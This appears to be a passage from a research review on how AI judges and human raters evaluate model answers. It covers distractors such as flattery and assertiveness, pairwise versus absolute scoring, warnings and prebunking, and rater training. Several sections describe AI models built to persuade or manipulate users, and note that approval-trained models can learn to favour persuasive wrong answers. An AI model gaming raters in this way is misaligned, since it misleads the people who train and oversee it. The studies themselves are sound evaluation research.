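Each judge first compared pairs of existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations on subjects such as writing and mathematics. The researchers then told o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to rewrite the rejected answer to include one distractor while leaving its factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip. They ran the same test with absolute scores.

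| Distractor added to the rejected answer | Flips, pairwise comparison | Flips, absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Tripathi's team also tested answers that were equally good by design. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules each, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and used a program to check that the answers followed all three. They told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. Under absolute scoring, the plain answer and the one with a distractor got the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the judge. In pairwise comparisons, the judges could declare a tie, which was always the right verdict, but they did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases.

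All these judges were AI models, and no published experiment appears to have repeated the test with people. AI judges and people can respond differently to style, as the flattery results from Bharadwaj's team showed. In a small check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without headings, bullet points and bold type. Four AI judges preferred the formatted answers, but the two people did not. Their preferences did seem to match those of a fifth AI judge, GPT-4o.

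### Do fewer flips mean better judgment?

A flip is a change from the judge's own earlier verdict, which may have been wrong. Whole-number scores are also harder to flip than pairwise choices, because a one-point change may only create a tie. If a judge gives two answers a 6 and a 5, the distractor has to add two points to the second score to reverse the order.

Some flips may even have been correct, because a capable model that rewrites a weak answer can make it clearer as well as more assertive. The test did not include a neutral rewrite for comparison, which Bharadwaj's team used to cancel out such side effects. If the rewriting made some answers better, the pairwise judges may have noticed improvements that the scores did not reflect.

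Tripathi and colleagues have stronger evidence from a test of accuracy. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. When they made the rule-breaking answer assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for both judges tested, especially if the answer broke only one or two rules. Accuracy under absolute scoring stayed about the same. But judges can easily deduct a point for a broken formatting rule, whereas a weak step in an argument may be too small a fault to change a score on a seven-point scale.

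*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares AI judges' verdicts with human labels on two datasets. The first has 319 deceptive pairs, in which one answer looks good but does not follow the user's instruction. The second has 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| AI judge | Deceptive pairs, absolute | Deceptive pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, absolute | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
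|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Absolute scoring did better than pairwise comparison on deceptive pairs but worse on ordinary ones. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the difference on deceptive pairs was only about two points.

The reversal may partly come from how the researchers calculated the scores. For the deceptive pairs, they used fractional scores, calculated from the probability the judge assigned to each point on the scale. For the ordinary pairs, they used the scores as given, which can tie even when one answer is better. The labels for the ordinary pairs were also based on which of the two answers people preferred, so a pairwise judge that shared those people's taste in style would have looked accurate.

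The researchers asked pairwise judges to explain their verdicts and examined 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses, but the judge still preferred that answer.

### What people gain from comparing

People often judge more accurately when they compare two items than when they score one at a time. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave crowdworkers seven tasks, five of which had known answers. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the estimates into choices, counting each tie as half an error.

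| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

These tasks involved no attempt to persuade, so the results show the benefit of comparing when style is not a problem. A second answer can also help raters notice what the first one leaves out, as in the warfarin example.

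### When ratings and choices conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings and comparisons of the same answers, written by a small language model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of answers and could call the two equal. The ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

| Result | Share of pairs |
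|---|---|
| Ratings and choice favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Equal under both methods | 13.3% |
| Equal under one method, with a winner under the other | 45.0% |
| Ratings and choice favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

So most conflicts involved a tie under one method, and reversals were much rarer. Ratings produced more ties than direct comparisons (40.8% versus 30.9%), as expected if ratings hide small differences.

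Much of the conflict between ratings and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal's team compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices would be about 63% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so changing the format apparently caused no more disagreement than changing the annotator.

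The study also doesn't show that people give more weight to style when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. In one example, annotators who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators scored denser answers higher but preferred the more accurate answer when comparing.

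The evaluation format affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its pairwise choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the choice-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained version 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained version did slightly better. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

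### Agreement about paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Five experts judged each of three categories (landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds). They assessed brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated each painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, then compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

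The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.795 for pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The average was higher for comparisons on all five qualities, and the differences were largest for overall quality and artistic conception.

Experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict expert and a lenient one can still prefer the same painting. Similarly, AI judges' scores in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) varied with the language of the answer, but the judges still usually rated the better answer in a pair at least as high as the worse one.

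The study's design may have favoured comparisons. The experts always made them after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings. A five-point scale also forces many ties among 50 paintings, whereas hundreds of comparisons can produce a full ranking. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 ratings, although Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments.

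A bias that raters share can increase their agreement, which makes their ratings look more reliable without making them more accurate. Suppose two raters choose between two equally correct answers. If both choose at random, they agree 50% of the time. If an assertive tone in one answer makes each rater 90% likely to choose it, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

The painting study can't distinguish shared bias from shared insight, because its paintings have no gold labels independent of expert opinion. Its questions were also about visual qualities, which art experts are supposed to judge. A rater checking a medical answer needs to ignore much of its visual and verbal appeal, so agreement about paintings is weak evidence that comparisons would help.

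### Asking the same judge again

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers when asked again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions. Each model compared every pair 50 times, with the order of the answers randomised, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's pairwise verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The rate exceeded 20% on 28% of the questions and reached 56% on one, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. The judges often chose a winner when their own scores for the two answers were almost the same. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

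Absolute scores did not solve the problem. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the typical difference between the answers. The answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room to score one above the other. These pairs were deliberately close, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs.

Repeating the comparison reduces the effect of random variation. In Yagubyan's test, a majority of 11 verdicts matched the result of all 50 about 95% of the time. Repetition cannot correct a consistent bias, just as it cannot correct errors in a shared reference answer. Yagubyan also did not check the verdicts against gold labels.

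### Scoring first, then comparing

Developers can combine the two formats by having raters score each answer against fixed requirements before comparing the answers. Raters then record any invented facts in an answer before the other answer's style can distract from them.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating process that combines scoring and comparison for SearchLLM, the model behind AI search on the Chinese platform RedNote. Experts first score each answer separately for basic requirements such as factual support, safety and format, then rank the answers side by side. Some experts see only the question and the answers, while others also see an AI judge's reasoning and evidence. Senior experts settle disagreements between the two groups.

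The researchers used these judgments to calibrate AI judges, then combined the judges' scores using a softer version of the gate described in the previous section. On 2,800 pairs, this reward system matched people's overall preference 86.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% and 70.9% for two other systems. In a live trial, users repeated their searches 2.81% less often than with the previous model. These results are for the whole system, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether scoring before comparing made the experts more accurate.

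Jeong and colleagues tested this order more directly with AI judges. Their method, PRePair, has a judge analyse each answer alone and then use both analyses to compare the answers. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. When GPT-3.5 instead analysed each answer with both in view, it reached only 37.6%, so separating the answers seems to have mattered more than writing analyses. On ordinary pairs, PRePair made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, but lowered that of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 by about three points.

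Raters can also mark errors while comparing two answers. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time or in two side by side. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time when they worked on one translation at a time and 68% of the time when they worked on two side by side. For English-to-German translations, the figures were 45% and 79%.

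Agreement between the translators, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, also rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese and from 0.23 to 0.36 for German. When they only chose the better translation without marking errors, agreement was 0.24 for both languages. Marking specific errors may keep raters' attention on content, though the study did not test this with translations that were polished but wrong.

After collecting both kinds of judgments, Zhao and colleagues used the comparisons to rank the paintings, then used a selection of ratings that the experts agreed on to place the ranking on the five-point scale. Two ways of calculating the combined scores gave almost identical results, which shows that the scores depend little on which of the two is used but doesn't show that the experts were right.

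### Ties and strength of preference

A simpler change is to let raters call two answers equal. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), guidelines for raters usually rule this out.

Suppose 40% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer B and 40% see no difference. If the undecided raters have to choose and do so at random, A wins 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry model then estimates A's lead as ln(60/40) = 0.41, instead of the ln(40/20) = 0.69 it would get from the raters with a preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses simulated data to show how such random choices distort the strength of preference that a reward model learns. Style could distort the result even more, because if all the undecided raters chose B for its confident tone, B would win 60 to 40.

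A tie button works only if raters use it well. The AI judges that Tripathi's team tested rarely declared a tie, even though a tie was always the correct answer. The painting experts' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group, perhaps because they overlooked real differences. Developers also have to use the ties in training. Bansal's team discarded them before training a reward model on the remaining choices, so the model never learned that those answers were equally good.

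Raters can also record how strong their preference is. When Song and colleagues had translators compare two translations without marking errors, the translators could rate either one "better" or "much better", or rate the two about the same. A translation lost one point if the other was "better" and two if it was "much better". A developer can then give less weight to a slight preference, which may come from tone alone. But the researchers did not compare this scale with a plain choice, and a rater taken in by a confident wrong answer may well mark it "much better".

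## Warning raters about persuasive wrong answers

A rater who marks a confident wrong answer "much better" may not expect an AI model to sound so sure when it is wrong. The methods described so far change what raters see or have to do. Developers can also tell raters how answers mislead people, perhaps in a single sentence on the screen. But this may only make raters stricter, as in the first section's example of a warning.

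### Three kinds of warning

Raters can receive a general warning that AI answers sometimes sound right but are wrong. The warning draws on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist a message more once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. A model trained on approval may not intend to persuade anyone, but its training can still favour persuasive answers.

A specific warning is about the answer being rated and might, for example, mark a doubtful sentence. It directs the rater's limited attention to where checking is most likely to find an error. Developers can only give such a warning if a person or program has already flagged a possible error.

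Prebunking teaches people to recognise a misleading technique before they meet it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains the theory that a weakened form of a misleading argument works like a vaccine, triggering critical thinking that protects against stronger forms. The weakened dose often combines a forewarning with a refutation. A trainer could show raters a short answer with an invented statistic and point out that the figure has no source. The method need not take long. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used five short videos about common manipulation techniques.

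### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the largest test of warnings about conversational AI. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans stated their view on a political topic, discussed it for at least three exchanges with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and then stated their view again. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics, such as traditional family ties, in the second.

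Some participants first read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present only one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, another group read the same text plus a specific warning about which position the AI would argue for.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Adding the specific warning made no significant difference. In the second experiment, the general warning alone reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and both warnings together reduced it by 3.5. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

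The size of the reduction depends on how one averages the results. The combined reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average change without a warning (8.4 points). But the two averages weight the experiments differently, and the second has a very wide margin of error (0.5 to 16.3). Either way, a warning of a few sentences made a conversation designed to persuade noticeably less persuasive.

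These results are not yet evidence about raters. Political attitudes have no gold label, so the experiments cannot show whether warned participants resisted bad arguments more than good ones. If they resisted both equally, the same warning could harm a rater's judgment. Suppose raters who know nothing about a subject would approve half of all answers, right or wrong, if they saw only the conclusions. After reading the explanations, they approve 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A warning that halves the influence of every explanation would bring these rates to 67.5% and 55%. This would lower the false positive rate, but it would also lower d' from 0.78 to 0.33, because the explanations contained useful information.

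A longer lesson has the same limitation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a language model going through training, including a stage where they chose the answer a reward model would prefer. Afterwards, these people had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI agent than people who had watched a video on the history of AI. But that figure combines results for a request for money with no stated cause, an appeal for a children's charity, and a hotel recommendation. Agreeing to the first is probably a mistake, while the other two have no right answer.

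### Warnings on right and wrong answers

No published experiment appears to have tested a warning on raters whose verdicts train a model. The closest is *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 paid participants on Prolific each judged 18 answers. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of every answer: one correct, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. Each participant saw six of each kind, all on different questions. About half the participants saw a notice with every answer saying that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

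| Answer | Average accuracy rating without warning (1–5) | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of wrong answer but not of correct answers, so participants were slightly better at telling them apart. The share of answers with minor fabrications that participants recognised as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share for major fabrications rose from 48% to 57%. Even with a warning on every item, participants missed most of the minor fabrications.

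Participants could also press "like" and "dislike" buttons, modelled on the ones ChatGPT uses for feedback. The warning raised the share of answers they disliked from 27% to 31%, and the increase came from wrong answers. The warning had no significant effect on likes. A developer who trained a model only on likes would therefore have gained little from the warning, even though participants had become better at judging accuracy.

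The wrong answers were also easier to suspect than those in the study by Wen and colleagues. To make a major fabrication, GPT-3.5 changed the colour "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and added a secret kept by the world's space agencies. A reminder to be careful may be enough for a rater to catch such an answer, but it helps less with a consistent argument built on a plausible invented figure.

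### Following good and bad advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a general and a more specific warning on people who were using AI advice. They asked 400 participants to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question without help, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

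One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw it with words highlighted in red if the model had assigned them a low probability. The fourth saw reasoning without a stated answer, which also makes it harder to follow the AI without thinking, though it is not a warning.

The table covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as good if it would have improved the participant's estimate, and as followed if the participant moved more than halfway towards it. The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

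| Display | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: d' | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

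On the logic questions, the disclaimer made people follow bad advice less often and good advice slightly more often. On the jars, it made them follow both less often, and d' did not change. This is possibly because participants can reread a logic question and find the flaw in an argument, but can do little to verify an estimate of how many beans are in a photograph. If so, a warning helps only when raters have some way to check an answer, which is a reason to combine it with a reference answer or an evidence check.

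The evidence that the disclaimer helped is weak. Its p-value is 0.04, and the researchers tested three displays on two tasks, so one such result could be luck. The result may also depend on the particular logic questions, since there were only two. On those questions, the highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. The red marks showed low-probability words, which are not necessarily errors, because a word can have a low probability when the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

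The disclaimer added hardly any time, whereas leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on advice about the jars relative to their first estimate. But in the DeepMind experiments described earlier, a caution on every assisted display did not stop raters from over-relying on the AI's verdicts.

### Warnings at the right moment

A specific warning may work better if it appears when the problem occurs. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that uses a separate AI model to monitor a conversation for manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand, and alerts the user with an animated dog. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI assistant that used such tactics.

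People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with alerts during the conversation. When the alert also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect.

The alerts changed what people did but not what they reported noticing. In every condition, most participants flagged no manipulative messages. In a rating interface that asks people to mark problems, a warning could therefore improve a rater's choice without producing useful marks. The study had only about 30 people per condition. Its main result covers only manipulative recommendations, so, as with political persuasion, we cannot tell whether the alerts would also have put people off good advice.

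An alert on an answer is in effect another AI verdict for the rater. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Among 40 wrong and 60 right answers, it flags 28 of the wrong ones, misses the other 12, and also flags 12 right ones. Raters who simply reject every flagged answer add nothing to the detector. They may also take the lack of a flag as a sign that an answer is safe, and approve the 12 missed errors more readily than they would have without the detector.

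### Does prebunking improve discrimination?

Researchers have tested prebunking mostly on news and social media posts, and they disagree about whether it helps people tell true from false or only makes them suspicious. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes the dispute. In 2023, critics reanalysed earlier experiments with games that teach manipulation techniques and found that players had become more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. An independent study the following year also found more scepticism without better discrimination.

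Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered with a much larger analysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 people. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more inclined to call everything false.

This is the best evidence for prebunking, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If their examples of misinformation shared unrealistically clear signs of being false, participants could have learned to spot those signs without becoming better at judging ordinary news.

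Other results are mixed. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports exploratory analyses in which inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action (by about a tenth of a standard deviation). It did not help with true statements or with false ones that supported climate action. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five experiments with 7,286 people in which training on emotional manipulation helped people identify the technique, but improved their judgment of truth only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

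Whether these results carry over to AI answers depends on how well the technique separates wrong answers from right ones. Suppose 60% of false news items use alarming language and only 20% of true ones do. A reader who rejects every alarming item catches 60% of the false ones but also rejects 20% of the true ones, which gives a d' of 1.09. If a model instead uses confident statistics in 60% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, a rater who rejects all those answers has a d' of zero. The second case may be closer to the rater's situation, because the same model writes both kinds of answer in much the same style. Prebunking should therefore teach raters to check answers that have a suspicious feature rather than reject them automatically.

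### Teaching the persuasion playbook

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model and then manual sorting to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The researchers turned the results into a briefing on 13 groups of strategies, how common they are and which tend to occur together. The full version included a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how a claim is presented, not whether it is true.

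The researchers first tested the briefing on simulated people. GPT-4o-mini answered as each of 50 personas based on real survey respondents, rating 280 claims from 1 to 7 for believability. The claims concerned events after the model's training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the researchers compiled the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. They then ran a similar experiment with 749 real people, each of whom rated 20 of the claims. The people who received the full briefing also practised on three claims with feedback.

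| Raters | Effect of the full briefing on the gap between ratings of true and false claims |
|---|---|
| Simulated people (GPT-4o-mini) | +1.29 points |
| Real people, all claims | +0.23 points (not significant) |
| Real people, unfamiliar claims | +0.42 points |
| Real people, familiar claims | +0.04 points (not significant) |

The average effect on the simulated people was more than five times the effect on real people. A developer who tested a warning only on simulated raters would have expected a large improvement, but real raters would probably have improved only a little, if at all.

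The 95% interval for unfamiliar claims barely excludes zero (0.03 to 0.80). Participants also reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. More people dropped out when the briefing described the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who stayed may have been more motivated. The briefing did not make people cynical, as the average rating of true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group.

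The reminder mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash, again answering as simulated people. When it received the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 and its ratings of false ones did not fall. Adding the reminder reversed this. Prebunking has backfired with other AI judges too. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), full prebunking messages led a small Llama model to rate generated items as more credible, while a simple instruction to be sceptical worked best for GPT-OSS-20B.

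Guo and colleagues also tested false claims written with knowledge of the same strategies. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims, some without guidance and some with increasingly detailed knowledge of the strategies. Only simulated people rated them, partly because the researchers did not want to show real participants so much deliberately persuasive falsehood. Knowledge of the strategies raised average believability from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. When the simulated people received the full briefing, their average rating of the most believable set fell to about 2.36, below the 2.68 for unguided claims rated without a briefing.

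This test included no true claims, so the fall could reflect greater suspicion of all claims. The writing model also received no reward for deceiving briefed raters. It had the strategies available, but it did not learn from experience which ones still worked after the briefing, as a model trained on those raters' verdicts could.

### Warnings over thousands of answers

Nahar's participants judged 18 answers and Guo's judged 20, but a professional rater may judge thousands. People gradually stop noticing a message that appears every time, an effect called habituation. Bo and colleagues name this as a limit of their disclaimer, which they expect to work best for new users or in short sessions because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. On a rating platform where most answers are right, a warning on every answer will usually be unfounded.

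Suppose a warning initially lowers the false positive rate by 20 percentage points, and this effect halves every 500 answers. The average reduction would be almost 20 points in an experiment with 18 answers, but only about 3 points over 5,000 answers. The rate of decline is invented, because no one appears to have measured it for raters of AI answers.

Research on computer security warnings suggests some ways to slow the decline. According to the studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, people habituate more slowly when a warning changes its appearance, and they disregard warnings less when the warnings don't interrupt another task. A rating interface could therefore vary the warning's appearance and show it between answers rather than while the rater is reading one. Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially likely, which again requires a way to predict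 errors.

The effect of prebunking can fade because people forget the training. In University of Oxford research reported by Neuroscience News, resistance to misinformation depended on how well people remembered the training, and reminders made the resistance last longer. Most experiments could not have detected any fading, since 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effect immediately.

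Tiredness may add to both problems. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report from a larger analysis of their own that people get worse at detecting fake news as they judge more of it. Late in a shift, a rater who remembers the warning may still be too tired to act on it.

A rater's lasting attitude to AI might have more effect than repeated warnings. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors in place, though this is a correlation, and more than half of the annotators hadn't answered the survey about their attitudes. The study also found little sign that annotators formed a lasting impression of the system's accuracy at the start of the task, which is some reason to doubt that a single warning on the first day would still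 have much effect by the thousandth answer. Developers could measure how long a warning's effect lasts by mixing answers with gold labels into the work of warned and unwarned raters, and comparing the groups' d' and c after every few hundred answers.

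## Training raters with practice and feedback

Warning raters that a polished answer may be wrong gives them no practice in finding the mistake. Industrial psychologists have tested longer training for half a century, mostly on people who rate employees' work. Those raters face a similar problem, because a good general impression of an employee can raise the scores they give to poor work.

### Rating actors against experts

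The usual experiment replaces employees with actors, so that researchers know how good each performance is. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) used eight videotapes, each showing a different manager talking with the same difficult subordinate. The scripts made each manager better at some things than at others. Fourteen psychologists and psychology graduate students studied the scripts and rated the tapes, and their average ratings became the "true scores", so accuracy in such a study means agreement with experts. The experts agreed closely with one another, and usually with the performance levels the scripts were meant to show.

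Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students to error training, accuracy training, a mixture of the two, or no training. Each course lasted about an hour and a half and used the same two tapes for practice. The students then rated the other six managers from 1 to 7 on five qualities, such as resolving conflict and building rapport.

### Training people to avoid rating errors

Rater error training describes suspicious patterns in people's ratings and tells raters to avoid them. The two main patterns are the halo effect and leniency, which makes everyone's scores too high.

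In Pulakos's version, the trainer tried to get students to rate the first manager high on everything by telling them he was a very good interviewer, although the experts had given him only 3.31 out of 7 for structuring the interview. The trainer then wrote everyone's scores on a flipchart, pointed out students who had made this error, and asked the group how to prevent it.

Such training changes the pattern of scores more reliably than it improves their accuracy. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, reviews the early evidence. In 1975, Borman taught managers about the halo effect. Their ratings then showed less of it but were not clearly more accurate. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found much the same with 123 students. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence found that raters with error training were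 less accurate than raters without it.

The likely reason is that raters can follow the advice without looking more closely at the work. Suppose a manager deserves 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6 on five qualities, and a rater gives five 6s. The scores are off by an average of 0.2 points. After error training, the rater avoids the uniform row and gives 7, 5, 6, 4 and 6. These scores appear to distinguish better between the qualities, but they are off by an average of 1.0 points. Several students who took Pulakos's mixed course said they had deliberately spread out their scores when they would have preferred to rate a manager more uniformly.

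| Training | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores | Spread of each manager's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The spread is a standard deviation, and the correlations are converted from the transformed averages in the thesis. Error training widened the spread by more than a third and improved the correlation, but it did not significantly reduce the distance from the true scores. The most accurate students had the narrowest spread, which suggests that similar scores are often deserved. Adding error training to accuracy training significantly lowered the correlation, though students on the mixed course had to learn more material in the same time.

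A developer could make the same mistake by telling raters not to let helpfulness and correctness scores move together. The correlation between the two scores would probably fall, and the training would look successful even if the raters missed as many false statements as before.

### Teaching a shared standard

Pulakos's accuracy training is an early form of frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what good, average and poor work looks like on each quality. On "developing the subordinate", for example, a manager at the top of the scale offers good suggestions for professional growth and promises to help. An average manager gives general suggestions but doesn't promise to help, and a poor one shows little interest. The students rated a practice tape, compared their scores and discussed which of the manager's actions justified a high or low rating.

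This training made ratings more accurate on only three of the five qualities. Ratings of building rapport and motivating the subordinate did not improve, perhaps because the scale described these qualities in vaguer terms, such as discussing problems in a "supportive way". If the same holds for AI answers, raters will learn more from the instruction "check that the cited page contains this figure" than from "reward trustworthy answers".

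The training also has to match the task. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) had 144 students either rate the managers from 1 to 7 or count how often the managers did certain things. Training in the standards reduced the average error on the 1-to-7 scale from 1.36 to 0.89, but it barely changed the error for students who counted (0.40, against 0.41 without rater training). Practice in noticing and counting specific actions halved the counting error to 0.20. Developers should therefore be careful about training raters on single answers and then asking them to compare pairs.

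### How much training helps

Meta-analyses show a clear average benefit from frame-of-reference training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) estimated its effect on accuracy at d = 0.83. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller effect, d = 0.50, with some measures of accuracy improving more than others.

Here d (not to be confused with d') is the difference in accuracy between the average trained and untrained rater, in standard deviations. If accuracy follows a normal curve, a d of 0.50 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, and a d of 0.83 means about 80%. The gap between accuracy training and no training in Pulakos's first experiment was nearly two standard deviations, so a developer who relied on that study alone would expect far too large a benefit from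 training.

Many early comparisons were also unfair. Stamoulis points out that in three of the six published tests of frame-of-reference training, only the frame-of-reference group had practice and feedback, and in two of those three it also had more training time. Bernardin and Pence tested a version without practice or feedback. Raters who received it were more accurate than those given error training, but no more accurate than those given no training.

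In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated the effects of practice, feedback and teaching the standards. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the gain. Raters at Google DeepMind also improved with practice. Teaching the standards made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. An earlier study in Stamoulis's review credited the standards and examples with the whole improvement, so the question isn't settled. If McCusker and Hauenstein are right, a developer who sends raters a longer guideline document may see agreement rise and wrongly conclude that the ratings are more accurate.

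Results with working professionals are less encouraging. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons used four assessment forms to rate trainees who were stitching and tying knots. Training had no significant effect on the reliability or validity of the ratings. Both tended to improve, but the margins of error were wide, and reliability stayed below the 0.8 required for high-stakes exams.

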